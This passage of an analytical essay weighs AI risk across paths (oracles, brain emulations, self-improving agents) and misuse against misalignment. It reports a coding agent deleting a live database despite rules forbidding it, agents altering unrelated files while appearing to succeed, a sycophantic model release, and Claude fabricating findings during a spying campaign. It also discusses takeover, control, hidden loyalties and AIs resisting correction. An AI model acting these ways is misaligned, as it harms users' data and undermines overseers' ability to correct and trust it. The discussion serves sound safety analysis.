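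The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database and later recovered all the data. Crane had complained that every token had unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower powers existed, but accepts that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their mind, while a program that sent the same command deleted it at once. Railway has since given programs the same delay.

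The agent's written rules prohibited running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had run one anyway, it listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence about the cause, since a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its behavior.

The case involved only one company, but the behaviour isn't unusual. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists irreversible actions on live systems by five products, and names vague instructions as one of the core causes. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives "prepare the directory for a clean run" as a harmless request that an unsafe agent could interpret too broadly. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of file-management tasks while still appearing to finish the job. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the risk as one of authorisation, because users rarely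 list everything that is off limits.

Stated side effects and doubts are useless if nobody has time to read them, and nine seconds is not enough. The safeguards that would have worked at PocketOS were outside the AI: a token that could only manage domains, a confirmation step the agent couldn't complete by itself, and a delay before deletion. Shah and colleagues think ordinary engineering like this can greatly reduce harm from an AI's honest mistakes, because no adversary is looking for a way around it. They recommend more capable AI, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, automatic checks on each action, and gradual deployment.

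Better alignment should make agents less willing to delete things nobody asked them to delete. But an agent with perfectly good aims could still mistake a live volume for a test one, so a company would be foolish to give up the 48-hour safeguard.

### Employers and editors of emulations

With a brain emulation, the well-meaning user is likely to be an employer, or an editor who adjusts the emulation's mind. For example, an employer might feel sorry for an emulated engineer who worries a lot and ask an editor to reduce her worry. She might then be happier and work faster, but eight months later approve a bridge that she would once have sent back. The employer wanted her to suffer less, but the worry was part of what made her careful.

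Overwork could happen just as innocently. If an emulation runs at five times human speed without a break, she lives through 35 days in one calendar week. A manager who would never ask anyone to work five weeks without a day off could do so by leaving a program running for a week. Limits on working hours would have to apply to the emulation's time instead of the manager's.

Clarification here means that the employer must get the emulated worker's consent before editing her, since afterwards she may be glad of the change only because it made her easier to please. An outside reviewer could compare her judgement with that of an unedited copy, looking especially for effects that build up over months, although the copy would also need rest and fair treatment.

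The employer can reverse an edit by restoring a copy of her state saved beforehand, but doing so after eight months would erase everything she had learned and lived through since. If emulations have experiences that matter morally, which nobody has established, undoing the edit could seriously harm her, and she might refuse. Short trials, with the length agreed in advance, would make both much less likely.

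Alignment does less to guard against the user's mistakes here than on the oracle path. A faithful emulation keeps her own values and can object, which helps if her employer listens. Alignment research might also help an editor predict whether making her worry less will make her less careful. But most of these safeguards protect the emulation from the user, while alignment concerns the emulation's goals. Intent alignment could make matters worse, because an emulation edited to want whatever her employer wants would work the 35 days without complaint. She needs protections closer to those in employment law and medical ethics.

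### Developers who approve what they don't understand

In recursive self-improvement, the well-intentioned user is a developer who approves changes to the next system without understanding them. The developer might ask for a higher test score when they want a better model, or forget to specify which behaviour must stay the same. After a few hundred successful approvals, they may barely read the next proposed change.

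OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows how this can happen even when people run the whole process. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately. The combined model also did well in most tests and pleased the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. Afterwards, the company promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test results are good. This safeguard is sensible because it lets a tester stop a release before anyone can explain what is wrong. It will be harder to maintain when AI proposes thousands of changes and few people have time to try them.

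Developers don't need to understand every change equally well. In MIRI's transcript of the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that the source of a mathematical proof doesn't matter if a reliable checker can verify it and the system that produced it can't break out and do damage. He was much more nervous about anything that directly decides how a system acts or modifies itself. Steinhardt thought proofs were an extreme case, and that people could also use other outputs without understanding their source, as long as they didn't accept them blindly. A developer could approve a faster routine once a checker has verified a proof that it gives the same results as the old one, but insist on understanding any change to the rewards.

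Better alignment would help a great deal on this path. An AI researcher that honestly reported side effects and doubts would give the developer most of what they need to decide well. The developer would still need independent checks on the research, both to confirm that the reports were honest and to catch anything an honest researcher might miss.

Rolling back a model also works only for a limited time. OpenAI began restoring the old model about four days after the rollout started. If the flattering model had written training data for its successor during those days, restoring the old model would not have removed the flattery from the successor. Developers could wait until each new model has been in use for a few weeks before letting it help train later ones. A three-week wait would be a minor delay if a generation takes a year, but if it takes a month, the wait would nearly double the time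 between models, and a developer in a race would be tempted to skip it.

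## What safeguards do malicious users call for, and can alignment make misuse worse?

An oracle that asks questions and states side effects protects people who want to avoid harm. Suppose the grower's neighbour wants to poison the river and asks the same oracle for a cheap mixture that kills fish. If the oracle warns him about fish, he only learns that he has found the right mixture. If it asks whether there is water nearby, he can say yes and get better advice.

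Intent alignment makes the oracle more useful to the malicious user. It would work out what he wanted, supply details he forgot to ask for, and tell him honestly where his plan was likely to fail. An oracle with different aims might mislead him, and the fish might survive as a result.

Malicious users also keep trying. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 harmful requests, it will almost certainly stop a careless user who makes one such request. A malicious user who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, even if they learn nothing from the failures.

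### Can success at alignment bring its own danger?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, ask whether people can reduce one of these dangers without increasing the other. They have in mind an AGI that is better than people at practically all intellectual work and pursues goals. The argument they examine has four premises:

1. A misaligned AGI would probably seek power, because power helps with most goals, and it would be able to disempower humanity.
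2. An aligned AGI does what the people it is aligned with want.
3. Some of those people may want to dominate everyone else, and an AGI would be powerful enough to let them.
4. Nobody can carry out a long plan with an AGI that ignores their aims, so misuse on this scale requires alignment to have largely worked.

If all four are true, AI could take over if alignment fails, and success could lead to a takeover by people. The philosopher Simon Friederich had already argued in 2023 that successful alignment carries this second risk.

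Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the first premise against two objections. The first is that a moderate amount of power might serve an AI's goals about as well as an extreme amount. They reply that this may be true of a limited goal, such as having fun tonight, but not of an open-ended one like maximising pleasure. The second is that an AGI might run on a collection of learned habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. They reply that such a system could still plan, and that many people would take control of humanity if they could do it safely, even though they don't maximise anything consistently either. They claim only that the risk is substantial, which is all the argument needs.

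The second premise depends on whom the AGI is aligned with. An AGI aligned with one company gives no weight to anyone else's interests, but if it is aligned with every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is outside the group to be harmed. So alignment doesn't by definition lead to misuse. In practice this offers little protection, because anyone able to retrain the system could narrow the group again.

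The fourth premise also has exceptions. Alignment comes in degrees, so an AGI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to help someone carry out a complicated plot. Another AGI could be reliable enough for one catastrophic act of misuse and still be likely to seize power later.

The risk of misuse also depends on how long alignment lasts. An AI is statically aligned if its goals match a person's at one time, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching as the person's goals change. A general who spends a year plotting a coup needs dynamic alignment, because an AI that shares only the aims he had in January may work against the plan he makes in June. Static alignment is therefore less useful for misuse, but it can turn into misalignment as people change their minds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't know which kind present training produces.

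They conclude that there is a trade-off whose size depends on the methods people use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment research cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 10 percent to 3 percent and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 1 percent to 4 percent. If the risks are independent, the total falls from 10.9 percent to 6.9 percent, so the research is worth doing. But if the research only cuts the takeover risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, the same rise in misuse risk increases the total from 3 percent to 5 percent. People who agree about misuse can therefore disagree about whether alignment research makes the world safer, because they disagree about how likely misalignment is.

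### Which methods help the wrong people?

Developers usually train a model's behaviour with feedback. People, or another AI, compare its answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The usual aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness training teaches the model to refuse malicious users, but those users want it to be helpful and honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model that was neither helpful nor honest would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless. Anthropic's researchers accepted a version of this point in 2022, when they introduced a method that uses feedback from an AI and acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train.

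In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with a trait such as honesty or power-seeking, then strengthen or weaken it. The same method can make a model more dishonest. Using it requires access to the model's internal activity, which usually means being the developer or having a copy of the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

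Corrigibility creates a similar problem. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, so they can fix a bad goal after discovering it. But whoever gains control of the AI can also give it a worse goal.

Robustness research is more promising because it tries to keep a model's behaviour stable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, which should make the model harder to misuse. But it can stabilise bad behaviour too, and a perfectly robust system with bad aims would be very hard to redirect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also recommend AI control, the practice of restricting and monitoring a model on the assumption that it may be misaligned. The same monitoring can help against malicious users.

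They propose a research programme called "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over what an AI does. The goal is sensible but difficult, because most ways of keeping an AI from seizing power involve controlling its behaviour. Their other recommendations are easier to adopt. They want technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of how people might misuse the method, and safety tests to cover misuse by the developers and by anyone who steals the weights.

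They put more weight on measures that reduce both risks, such as slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess a system before release, and making companies liable for harm. A law requiring outside assessment before release, for example, doesn't give anyone a better tool for controlling an AI.

All this rests mainly on reasoning about how people could use a handful of methods. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't measure how much any of the methods has increased misuse, and they call their conclusion speculative. It is also hard to know what to compare the present with, because without these methods companies would probably have sold fewer AI products, not just less obedient ones.

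### Is control the wrong thing to worry about?

Nielsen (2025) considers that alternative world important in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it gives, whether a person or the AI itself uses that power. A deep understanding of nature is both useful and dangerous. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons.

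Nielsen's example of a malicious user is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. Its leaders eventually wanted to start the apocalypse they had predicted. According to a historian he quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, far fewer than it intended. Nielsen worries that AI would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

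This concern rests on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some technology could end humanity or kill most people and is cheap and easy enough for a small group to use. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and says that nobody knows of one yet. He argues that if one exists, a superintelligence could find it in a few years, when it might otherwise have taken centuries. Aligning one AI to keep the recipe secret wouldn't help for long, because armed forces, open-source groups and people who object to any limit on knowledge would build systems without that restriction.

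He also thinks alignment research brings this world closer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and its success helped start a race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen says he fears that many people working on alignment at AI companies have made human extinction more likely, and he desperately hopes he is wrong.

The example is good evidence that alignment research can make an AI product more successful. It is weaker evidence that such research speeds up the race as a whole, because language models were already improving quickly and somebody might have found another way to make them usable. Nielsen accepts that alignment reduces the risk of an AI getting out of control. If that risk is large, reducing it may justify bringing powerful AI forward by a year or two.

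Nielsen thinks the best objection to his view is that people have other ways to stop a cult. Companies that make genetic material can screen their orders, police can investigate, and AI can help both. He replies that this has worked because technology has usually changed slowly enough for institutions to adapt. So he would judge safety work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere. This test is useful for choosing between projects, but alignment is still necessary because governments that use AI to defend against a cult need to know that it is really helping them.

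### Should an AI obey or refuse?

One reply to these arguments is to build AI that has good values and refuses to help the neighbour. Current assistants already combine this approach with obedience. They try to do what the user wants but refuse some requests, and GPT-4 resisted harmful requests even from its own designers.

An AGI that strongly wanted to prevent misuse could do much better than that. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect it to succeed in most cases because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. Its tendency to preserve its own goals, usually a reason to fear an AI, would help here by making it hard for a thief to change them. They suggest that researchers look for ways to use this tendency without making a takeover much more likely.

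But if the developers gave the system slightly wrong values, the same firmness would make it resist their attempts to fix them, just as it would resist the thief. A commenter on the essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that nobody in the early Industrial Revolution foresaw climate change, and that a superintelligence will probably have side effects just as hard to foresee. If people can't change its values, they can't correct for those effects. The commenter adds that people don't agree on which values are right.

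Another commenter prefers an "artificial conscience", modelled on that of a good and wise person. Developers would test it extensively before using it, and the AI would let people shut it down even if they couldn't change its values. This is an improvement, because a thief gains much less from shutting a system down than from redirecting it. But shutting down an AI that runs hospitals or power grids could do great damage, so people might tolerate a lot of bad behaviour before doing so.

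Somebody also has to decide whose conscience to copy. An AI modelled on a pacifist might refuse to help a country defend itself, and an AI that is strict about poisons might refuse to tell a doctor how a patient's overdose works. If a few companies supply AI to most of the world, their views about what to refuse affect far more people than any one doctor's or librarian's. Value alignment therefore protects people from malicious users by giving more power to developers, who could themselves be malicious.

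The essay predicts that the first AGIs will probably follow orders rather than be value-aligned, partly because people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. Obedience also seems easier to build, and it lets people correct errors as they go. The essay expresses the hope that people will later use obedient AI to work out value alignment.

A narrow set of firm refusals seems easier to defend than either extreme. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't help to start a pandemic, so a developer could make that refusal very hard to change while leaving most of the AI's behaviour open to correction. This compromise still depends on the developer, and it wouldn't protect the river, because poisoning fish is far less serious than starting a pandemic and the information has many honest uses.

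### An oracle with nothing to hide

An oracle with no aims of its own would remove most of the danger from misalignment, but it could still explain how to do harm. Suppose misalignment makes up 80 percent of an oracle's total risk and misuse makes up 20 percent. If a design like Scientist AI removed 90 percent of the misalignment risk, misuse would make up about 71 percent of the remaining risk, even though misuse was no more likely than before.

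Misuse might also become more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a system with little agency can't try to resist misuse, so they expect lower agency to reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse. Karnofsky's tool, for example, wouldn't refuse the neighbour's request, so protection has to come from outside the tool.

Shah and colleagues start by testing whether a model can give dangerous help, since one that can't needs no special safeguards against misuse. For a model that can, they would combine several layers of protection. Ideally, developers would remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, but nobody has managed to do this reliably, and it could damage legitimate uses. In the meantime, developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests.

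Another safeguard is to filter and monitor use with a classifier, a separate program that estimates how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. It can block an exchange or pass it to a person. The main difficulty is that malicious users are rare. Suppose an oracle has 10 million users, 100 of whom are malicious, and its classifier flags 99 percent of the malicious users and 1 percent of the others. It will flag 99 malicious users and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flagged user in 1,000 will be malicious. Reporting all of them to the police would be absurd, but asking them to prove their identity before continuing with a dangerous subject might be reasonable.

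Identity checks are also the basis of staged access. A developer can offer a dangerous capability only to people it has vetted, such as hospital researchers or the engineers who protect a power grid, and widen access later if nothing goes wrong. This would help against the neighbour if the oracle reserved detailed advice on toxic mixtures for licensed users. The grower could ask a licensed agronomist, though this would take some time and money.

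None of these layers is much use if somebody steals the model, so Shah and colleagues also want strong security for the weights, with very few people able to access them alone. To test these safeguards, they would have a separate team try to misuse the model, with extra advantages because a real attacker might put in far more effort. They also want AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly finding and repairing flaws in critical software.

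Several layers of safeguards are better than one, but like AI checkers, they can share blind spots. A request that looks innocent enough to get past one layer will tend to get past the others.

### How much does AI help malicious people now?

The evidence varies considerably with the kind of harm. Two red-team studies from 2024, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite, compared plans for a biological attack by people who had only the internet with plans by people who also had a language model. Neither found a significant difference in how workable the plans were. Models have improved a lot since then, and developers have reported more signs that they could help with such attacks. But many would-be attackers lack the laboratory skills and equipment to carry out a plan.

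*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that directly tested those skills in 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Most earlier hands-on studies had been very short or had ten participants or fewer. In this trial, participants attempted five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and researchers randomly gave some of them access to language models. Few people in either group completed the whole series of tasks, and access to the models made no significant difference.

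That is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people succeeded in either group. Newer models may help more, and people with some training may benefit in ways that beginners don't.

The evidence is more worrying for cyberattacks, which don't require laboratory skills. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people made only a few important decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded. The account is Anthropic's own, but the company had little reason to exaggerate how useful its product was to spies.

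The same report gives some direct support for the trade-off. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made things up, which slowed the attackers because they had to check its claims. Training Claude to be more honest with its users would have helped the attackers, while training it to better recognise and refuse such work would have hindered them. The overall effect of alignment training therefore depends on whether honesty or refusal improves faster.

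### Open models and the four-month limit

Refusals, filters and identity checks work best when people can use a model only through its developer's service. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't monitor or withdraw those copies, and refusal training offers much less protection. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an open-weight model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

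In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a dangerous ability follows that pattern, restricting access to the first model that has it will keep it from most malicious users for only about four months. That delay could still be very useful. If hospitals and banks need six weeks to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, giving the model to defenders first lets them finish with over two months to spare. But if a country needs two years to pass and enforce a law on screening genetic orders, four months is only a sixth of the time it needs.

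The four-month lag is an average for general ability, and a particular dangerous skill might take much longer to reach open models. The developers of these models could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Running the largest open models takes expensive hardware, which excludes some malicious users but not governments or well-funded criminals.

Banning open models would also have drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that open models let independent researchers study safety, and that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes a different and perhaps worse kind of misuse easier. They don't claim to know which effect is larger. Protections that don't depend on the model, such as screening genetic orders and patching software, become more important as open models catch up.

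### Stolen and coerced emulations

A brain emulation of a cruel person could be malicious without anyone misusing it, so screening has to start with who is emulated. But a dictator would presumably choose someone loyal to him, and better emulation technology would reproduce that loyalty more accurately.

An emulation of a decent person can become a victim of misuse as well as a tool for it. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer running an emulation could erase or change it, or copy it undetected. For example, criminals might steal a copy of an emulated virologist. She has good values and would refuse to help them if she were free. But they would control everything she sees and could threaten or edit her. They could also keep her for years without anyone knowing that the copy exists, since the original might still be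 safe at work.

A more faithful emulation would do nothing to prevent this, and it would have more of the virologist's expert knowledge. If emulations can suffer, it would also be a better hostage for the criminals. So on this path, most of the protection has to come from computer security and law.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger depends largely on computer security. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could effectively enforce their rights over computing time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if attackers could easily steal that time. For example, a government could secretly run thousands of copied engineers on other people's machines.

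Their advice about openness also depends on computer security. If people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, publishing the technology should make it safer, but if computers are hopelessly insecure, publishing it may be more dangerous. They tentatively favoured openness. They also thought emulation would be safer if it arrived early, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

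The computing power needed to run an emulation offers some protection for now. A thief who copies the data still needs about 20,000 high-end chips to do much with it, and the owners of a large data centre might notice somebody using that many. This protection will shrink as chips improve or people find ways to run emulations with less computing power.

Chomanski thinks emulations need good institutions more than they need virtuous owners. He starts from a definition on which a person is vulnerable to anyone who is the only possible supplier of something essential and is free to withhold it. An emulation that depends on one company for computing power is extremely vulnerable, but it would be less so if it could choose among several independent hosts. So Chomanski prefers competing institutions to a single central authority.

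Letting emulations move between competing hosts protects them better from bad employers than from thieves. More hosts mean more places to steal a copy from, and a stolen copy can't ask to move. A licensing system could let many hosts compete while requiring each to keep a record of every copy it runs, restrict access to stored minds, and let inspectors speak to the emulations in private.

Even perfectly secure emulation would not address Nielsen's main worry. He argues that greater intelligence would bring more dangerous knowledge whether it runs on carbon or silicon. A thousand honest emulated scientists could still publish a discovery that somebody else uses as a weapon.

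### Whoever controls the leading system

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent. That definition fits a chatbot used by strangers, but under recursive self-improvement the most dangerous user may be the developer, or a government that controls it. A small lead in AI research could grow quickly once AI does the research, and whoever directs the leading system could have abilities nobody else can match.

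AI systems that obey one person could make a coup easier because they could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers who might otherwise refuse to take part or warn the public. Intent alignment would make such a coup more practical, since a plotter needs systems that reliably carry out orders over a long time. Refusal training offers little protection if the plotter can order the training team to undo it.

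A coup could also begin without the involvement of the company's leaders. An engineer might secretly train a system to favour one person while behaving normally for everyone else. If that system then helped design its successors, it could pass that loyalty on along with its other aims. Better methods for preserving a system's aims would preserve the loyalty too.

Some alignment research would help against both misuse and misalignment. A method that finds hidden aims in a model should be able to find a hidden loyalty, whether a person put it there or it arose by accident. Someone who plots to seize a country with AI also takes a serious risk of misalignment, because he has to trust the AI with a lot of power and can't easily ask other people to check it without revealing the plot. An attempted coup could therefore turn into a takeover by the AI.

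Spreading powerful systems more widely would make it harder for one person to dominate, but it could also give everyone who has one a reason to attack first. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which many people have obedient AGIs that can improve themselves. Each of them would be safest if nobody attacked, but whoever attacked first would probably win. The author fears that the worst person would strike first, because decent people are more reluctant to risk mass destruction.

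The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner has an independent 1 percent chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 5 percent with five owners and about 63 percent with 100. The author thinks a handful of governments might manage to live with such systems for a while, much as nine countries have so far lived with nuclear weapons.

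A commenter objected that if attacking first works so well, the first project to build an AGI could use the same advantage to stop others from building one. The author agreed that it could but doubted that well-meaning people would do so in time, and later decided that the first group probably would try, even at great risk. The scenario depends on attack being easier than defence. If AI turned out to help defenders more, having several owners could be much safer than having one.

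The safeguards on this path are mostly rules about who can give the leading system orders. A company could require several people to approve any major instruction or change to the training, and keep a record that outside auditors can read. The auditors could check a system for hidden loyalties before it helps train its successor. A government could require that more than one institution has access to systems of similar strength, so that they can check on each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want companies to publish enough about their training for outsiders to see how those companies balance their own interests against everyone else's.

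Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover by a misaligned AI, because a human plotter still depends for some time on colleagues, suppliers and courts. Laws and institutions can no longer restrain a sufficiently powerful AI that wants to disempower humanity once it is loose. But governments have to set up the rules against misuse while they can still enforce them, because a company whose systems are stronger than the government's could ignore auditors.

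## How much is alignment research worth when the path is unknown?

Governments and donors can pay for alignment research, for measures against misuse, or for both, but they have to decide before anyone knows which kind of AGI will come first. One way to estimate the value of alignment research in the meantime is to multiply three numbers for each path and add up the results:

probability of the path × risk from unintended aims without research × share of that risk research could remove

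The total is how much research lowers the overall chance of catastrophe. If alignment research is irrelevant to a path, that path adds nothing to the total, because either it carries no risk or research can't remove any of the risk.

### An example with invented numbers

Every input in this table is invented.

| What comes first | Probability | Risk without research | Share research removes | Product |
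|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| Emulation | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| Self-improving agents | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.056 |

The products add up to 0.0612, so research would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 6 percentage points. More than nine-tenths of that reduction comes from self-improving agents.

The table assumes that whatever comes first is also the last thing anyone builds, but people have strong economic reasons to turn oracles into agents. Suppose 80 percent of the worlds that start with oracles go on to self-improving agents, with the same risk as before. This adds 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.20 × 0.4, or 0.016, which is more than three times the oracle's own 0.005. Most of the reason to do alignment research in an oracle world would then be the agents that come later. If 80 percent of emulation worlds go the same way, they add another 0.0032, or sixteen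 times emulation's own term. (Both additions are slightly too high, because a few worlds wouldn't survive the first stage.)

The total is now about 8 percentage points. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0 points |
| Oracles come first in 50 percent of worlds, agents in 45 percent | 8.1 points |
| Research removes 80 percent of the oracle's risk instead of 40 percent | 8.5 points |
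| Oracle worlds never go on to agents | 6.4 points |
| The risk from agents is 5 percent instead of 20 percent | 2.4 points |
| Research removes 10 percent of the risk from agents instead of 40 percent | 2.4 points |

Doubling the chance that oracles come first barely changes the value of alignment research, because 89 percent of worlds still reach agents eventually, down from 94 percent. That value depends mainly on how dangerous agents are and how much of the danger research can remove. People who disagree completely about whether oracles will come first can still agree about the value of alignment research, as long as they all expect agents eventually.

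These figures are for all alignment research together, but a donor usually decides whether to fund a little more. If hiring 10 percent more researchers meant that research removed 41 percent of the risk from agents instead of 40 percent, the extra researchers would reduce the risk by about 0.19 percentage points.

Some alignment research also makes AI more useful to malicious people, which reduces its net benefit. Suppose this adds 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophic misuse in every world that reaches agents. The expected harm is 0.94 × 0.03, or about 2.8 points, which leaves a net benefit of 5.2 points. If the risk from agents were 5 percent, the benefit would be only 2.4 points, so the research would do slightly more harm than good. With these numbers, it breaks even when the risk from agents is about 6 percent.

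### What surveys say about the path

Real estimates of the first input are hard to find. Müller and Bostrom came fairly close to asking for them in a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about 550 people which research approaches might contribute most to an AI able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked. Cognitive science was chosen by 48 percent, artificial neural networks by 40 percent, large datasets by 36 percent and whole brain emulation by 29 percent.

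Respondents could tick several approaches, and an approach can contribute a lot without getting there first, so the 29 percent is not a probability that emulation will come first. The figure also depends heavily on who answered. Among people who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford, 46 percent chose emulation, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors did. The survey is now mostly of historical interest, since neural networks trained on large datasets have got much further than the approach that came top.

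Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon AI would greatly surpass people after reaching human level. The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Most respondents expected AI to greatly surpass people eventually, but thought a rapid takeoff unlikely.

For emulation, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes an estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom of about a 50 percent chance by 2064. This doesn't give the chance that emulation comes first either, because that depends on how soon its competitors arrive. According to the review, faster or slower progress in deep learning, the method behind present AI systems, may not change the pace of emulation to the same extent. If deep learning stalled for thirty years, emulation would have a much better chance of coming first, even if brain research went no faster.

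The most recent figures come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which asked 67 experts which kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median answers were 50 percent for machine learning, 15 percent for brain simulation, 10 percent for anything else and 20 percent for never. The average answer for brain simulation was about 23 percent when "never" was excluded.

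That is probably too high for AGI. The experts thought brain simulations were more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience, so some may expect machine learning to produce an AGI that feels nothing, with a conscious emulation following much later. 89 percent thought conscious systems were unlikely to arrive before AGI. The invented example's 5 percent is consistent with these answers, as are 2 percent and 10 percent. Neither survey covered whether the first AGI would only answer questions.

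### Models of the paths

A model can break these probabilities into parts that are easier to argue about. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) does this for AI that builds successively more intelligent AI. It uses fault trees, which engineers draw to show which combinations of failures would cause an accident, and adds measures that could prevent each failure. For example, if a disaster requires both that an AI has dangerous aims and that nobody contains it, either safe aims or containment would prevent the disaster.

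*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) covers more paths. It builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk, turning it into software in which people can enter their own probabilities. The model has six named routes to human-level AI, including deep learning, brain emulation and neuromorphic AI, plus a catch-all for methods nobody has thought of yet. A route succeeds once its hardware and software are both ready, though emulation must also overcome legal and social objections. The first route to succeed determines the kind of AI, which affects what safety research people need.

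This method has two biases that work in opposite directions. The model uses the earliest date among the routes, so if three routes would all succeed in 2040 but the estimates for them are 2034, 2040 and 2046, its answer is 2034, which is too early. Within a route, it uses the latest date among the requirements, so it tends to use an estimate that is too late. The modellers don't know which bias is larger. The model also represents feedback loops poorly, which is a serious limitation when one of the subjects is self-improving AI. It is more useful for finding out why two people disagree than for working out who is right.

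### An estimate of the risk

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, estimates the risk using forecasts from the website Metaculus. Metaculus users gave a 38 percent chance that the human population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46 percent chance that AI would be the cause if that happened. The essay multiplies these to get about 17 percent. It then divides by 65 percent, its figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, and gets a 26 percent risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

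Next, it sorts the catastrophes into scenarios by how intense competition is, how fast AI advances, whether one system dominates, and whether the AI is aligned. For each scenario, it estimates how often loss of control over an AGI would cause the catastrophe and how often humanity could recover.

| | Loss of control | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity can't recover | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Humanity can recover | 3.3% | 10.9% |
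| All catastrophes | 9.1% | 16.9% |

The split is about even only for catastrophes from which humanity can't recover. Other causes, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely, account for nearly two-thirds of the total. The essay therefore recommends that Open Philanthropy fund protection against them as well as work on misaligned AI. This advice is reasonable even if the exact split is wrong, because alignment research does much less about a war between people than about an AI that escapes human control.

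The calculation has several weaknesses. Dividing by 65 percent assumes that AI causes a catastrophe only in worlds where AGI arrives by 2070. The scenario probabilities are single guesses without ranges, as the essay acknowledges. It also mentions that reviewers of an earlier estimate by Carlsmith used the same framework but reached risk estimates about six orders of magnitude apart. Disagreement that large about the risk implies equally large disagreement about the value of reducing it.

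The 5.7 percent forecast also already allows for whatever research the forecaster expects people to do, so it shouldn't be used as the risk without research. If that research removes 40 percent of the risk, the risk without it is 5.7 ÷ 0.6, or 9.5 percent. Using 9.5 percent for agents in the invented example gives a benefit of about 4.1 percentage points, or 1.3 after subtracting the added misuse. Using 5.7 percent would make research look slightly harmful.

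### Which research carries over?

If nobody knows the path, research that helps on several paths seems like a safer choice than research tied to one. Evaluation, or testing how a system behaves, transfers best across paths because a test for deception needs only the system's answers or actions. The tests would still differ by path. Testers might examine an agent in a simulated office for a day but might have to follow an emulation for months to see whether its values drift.

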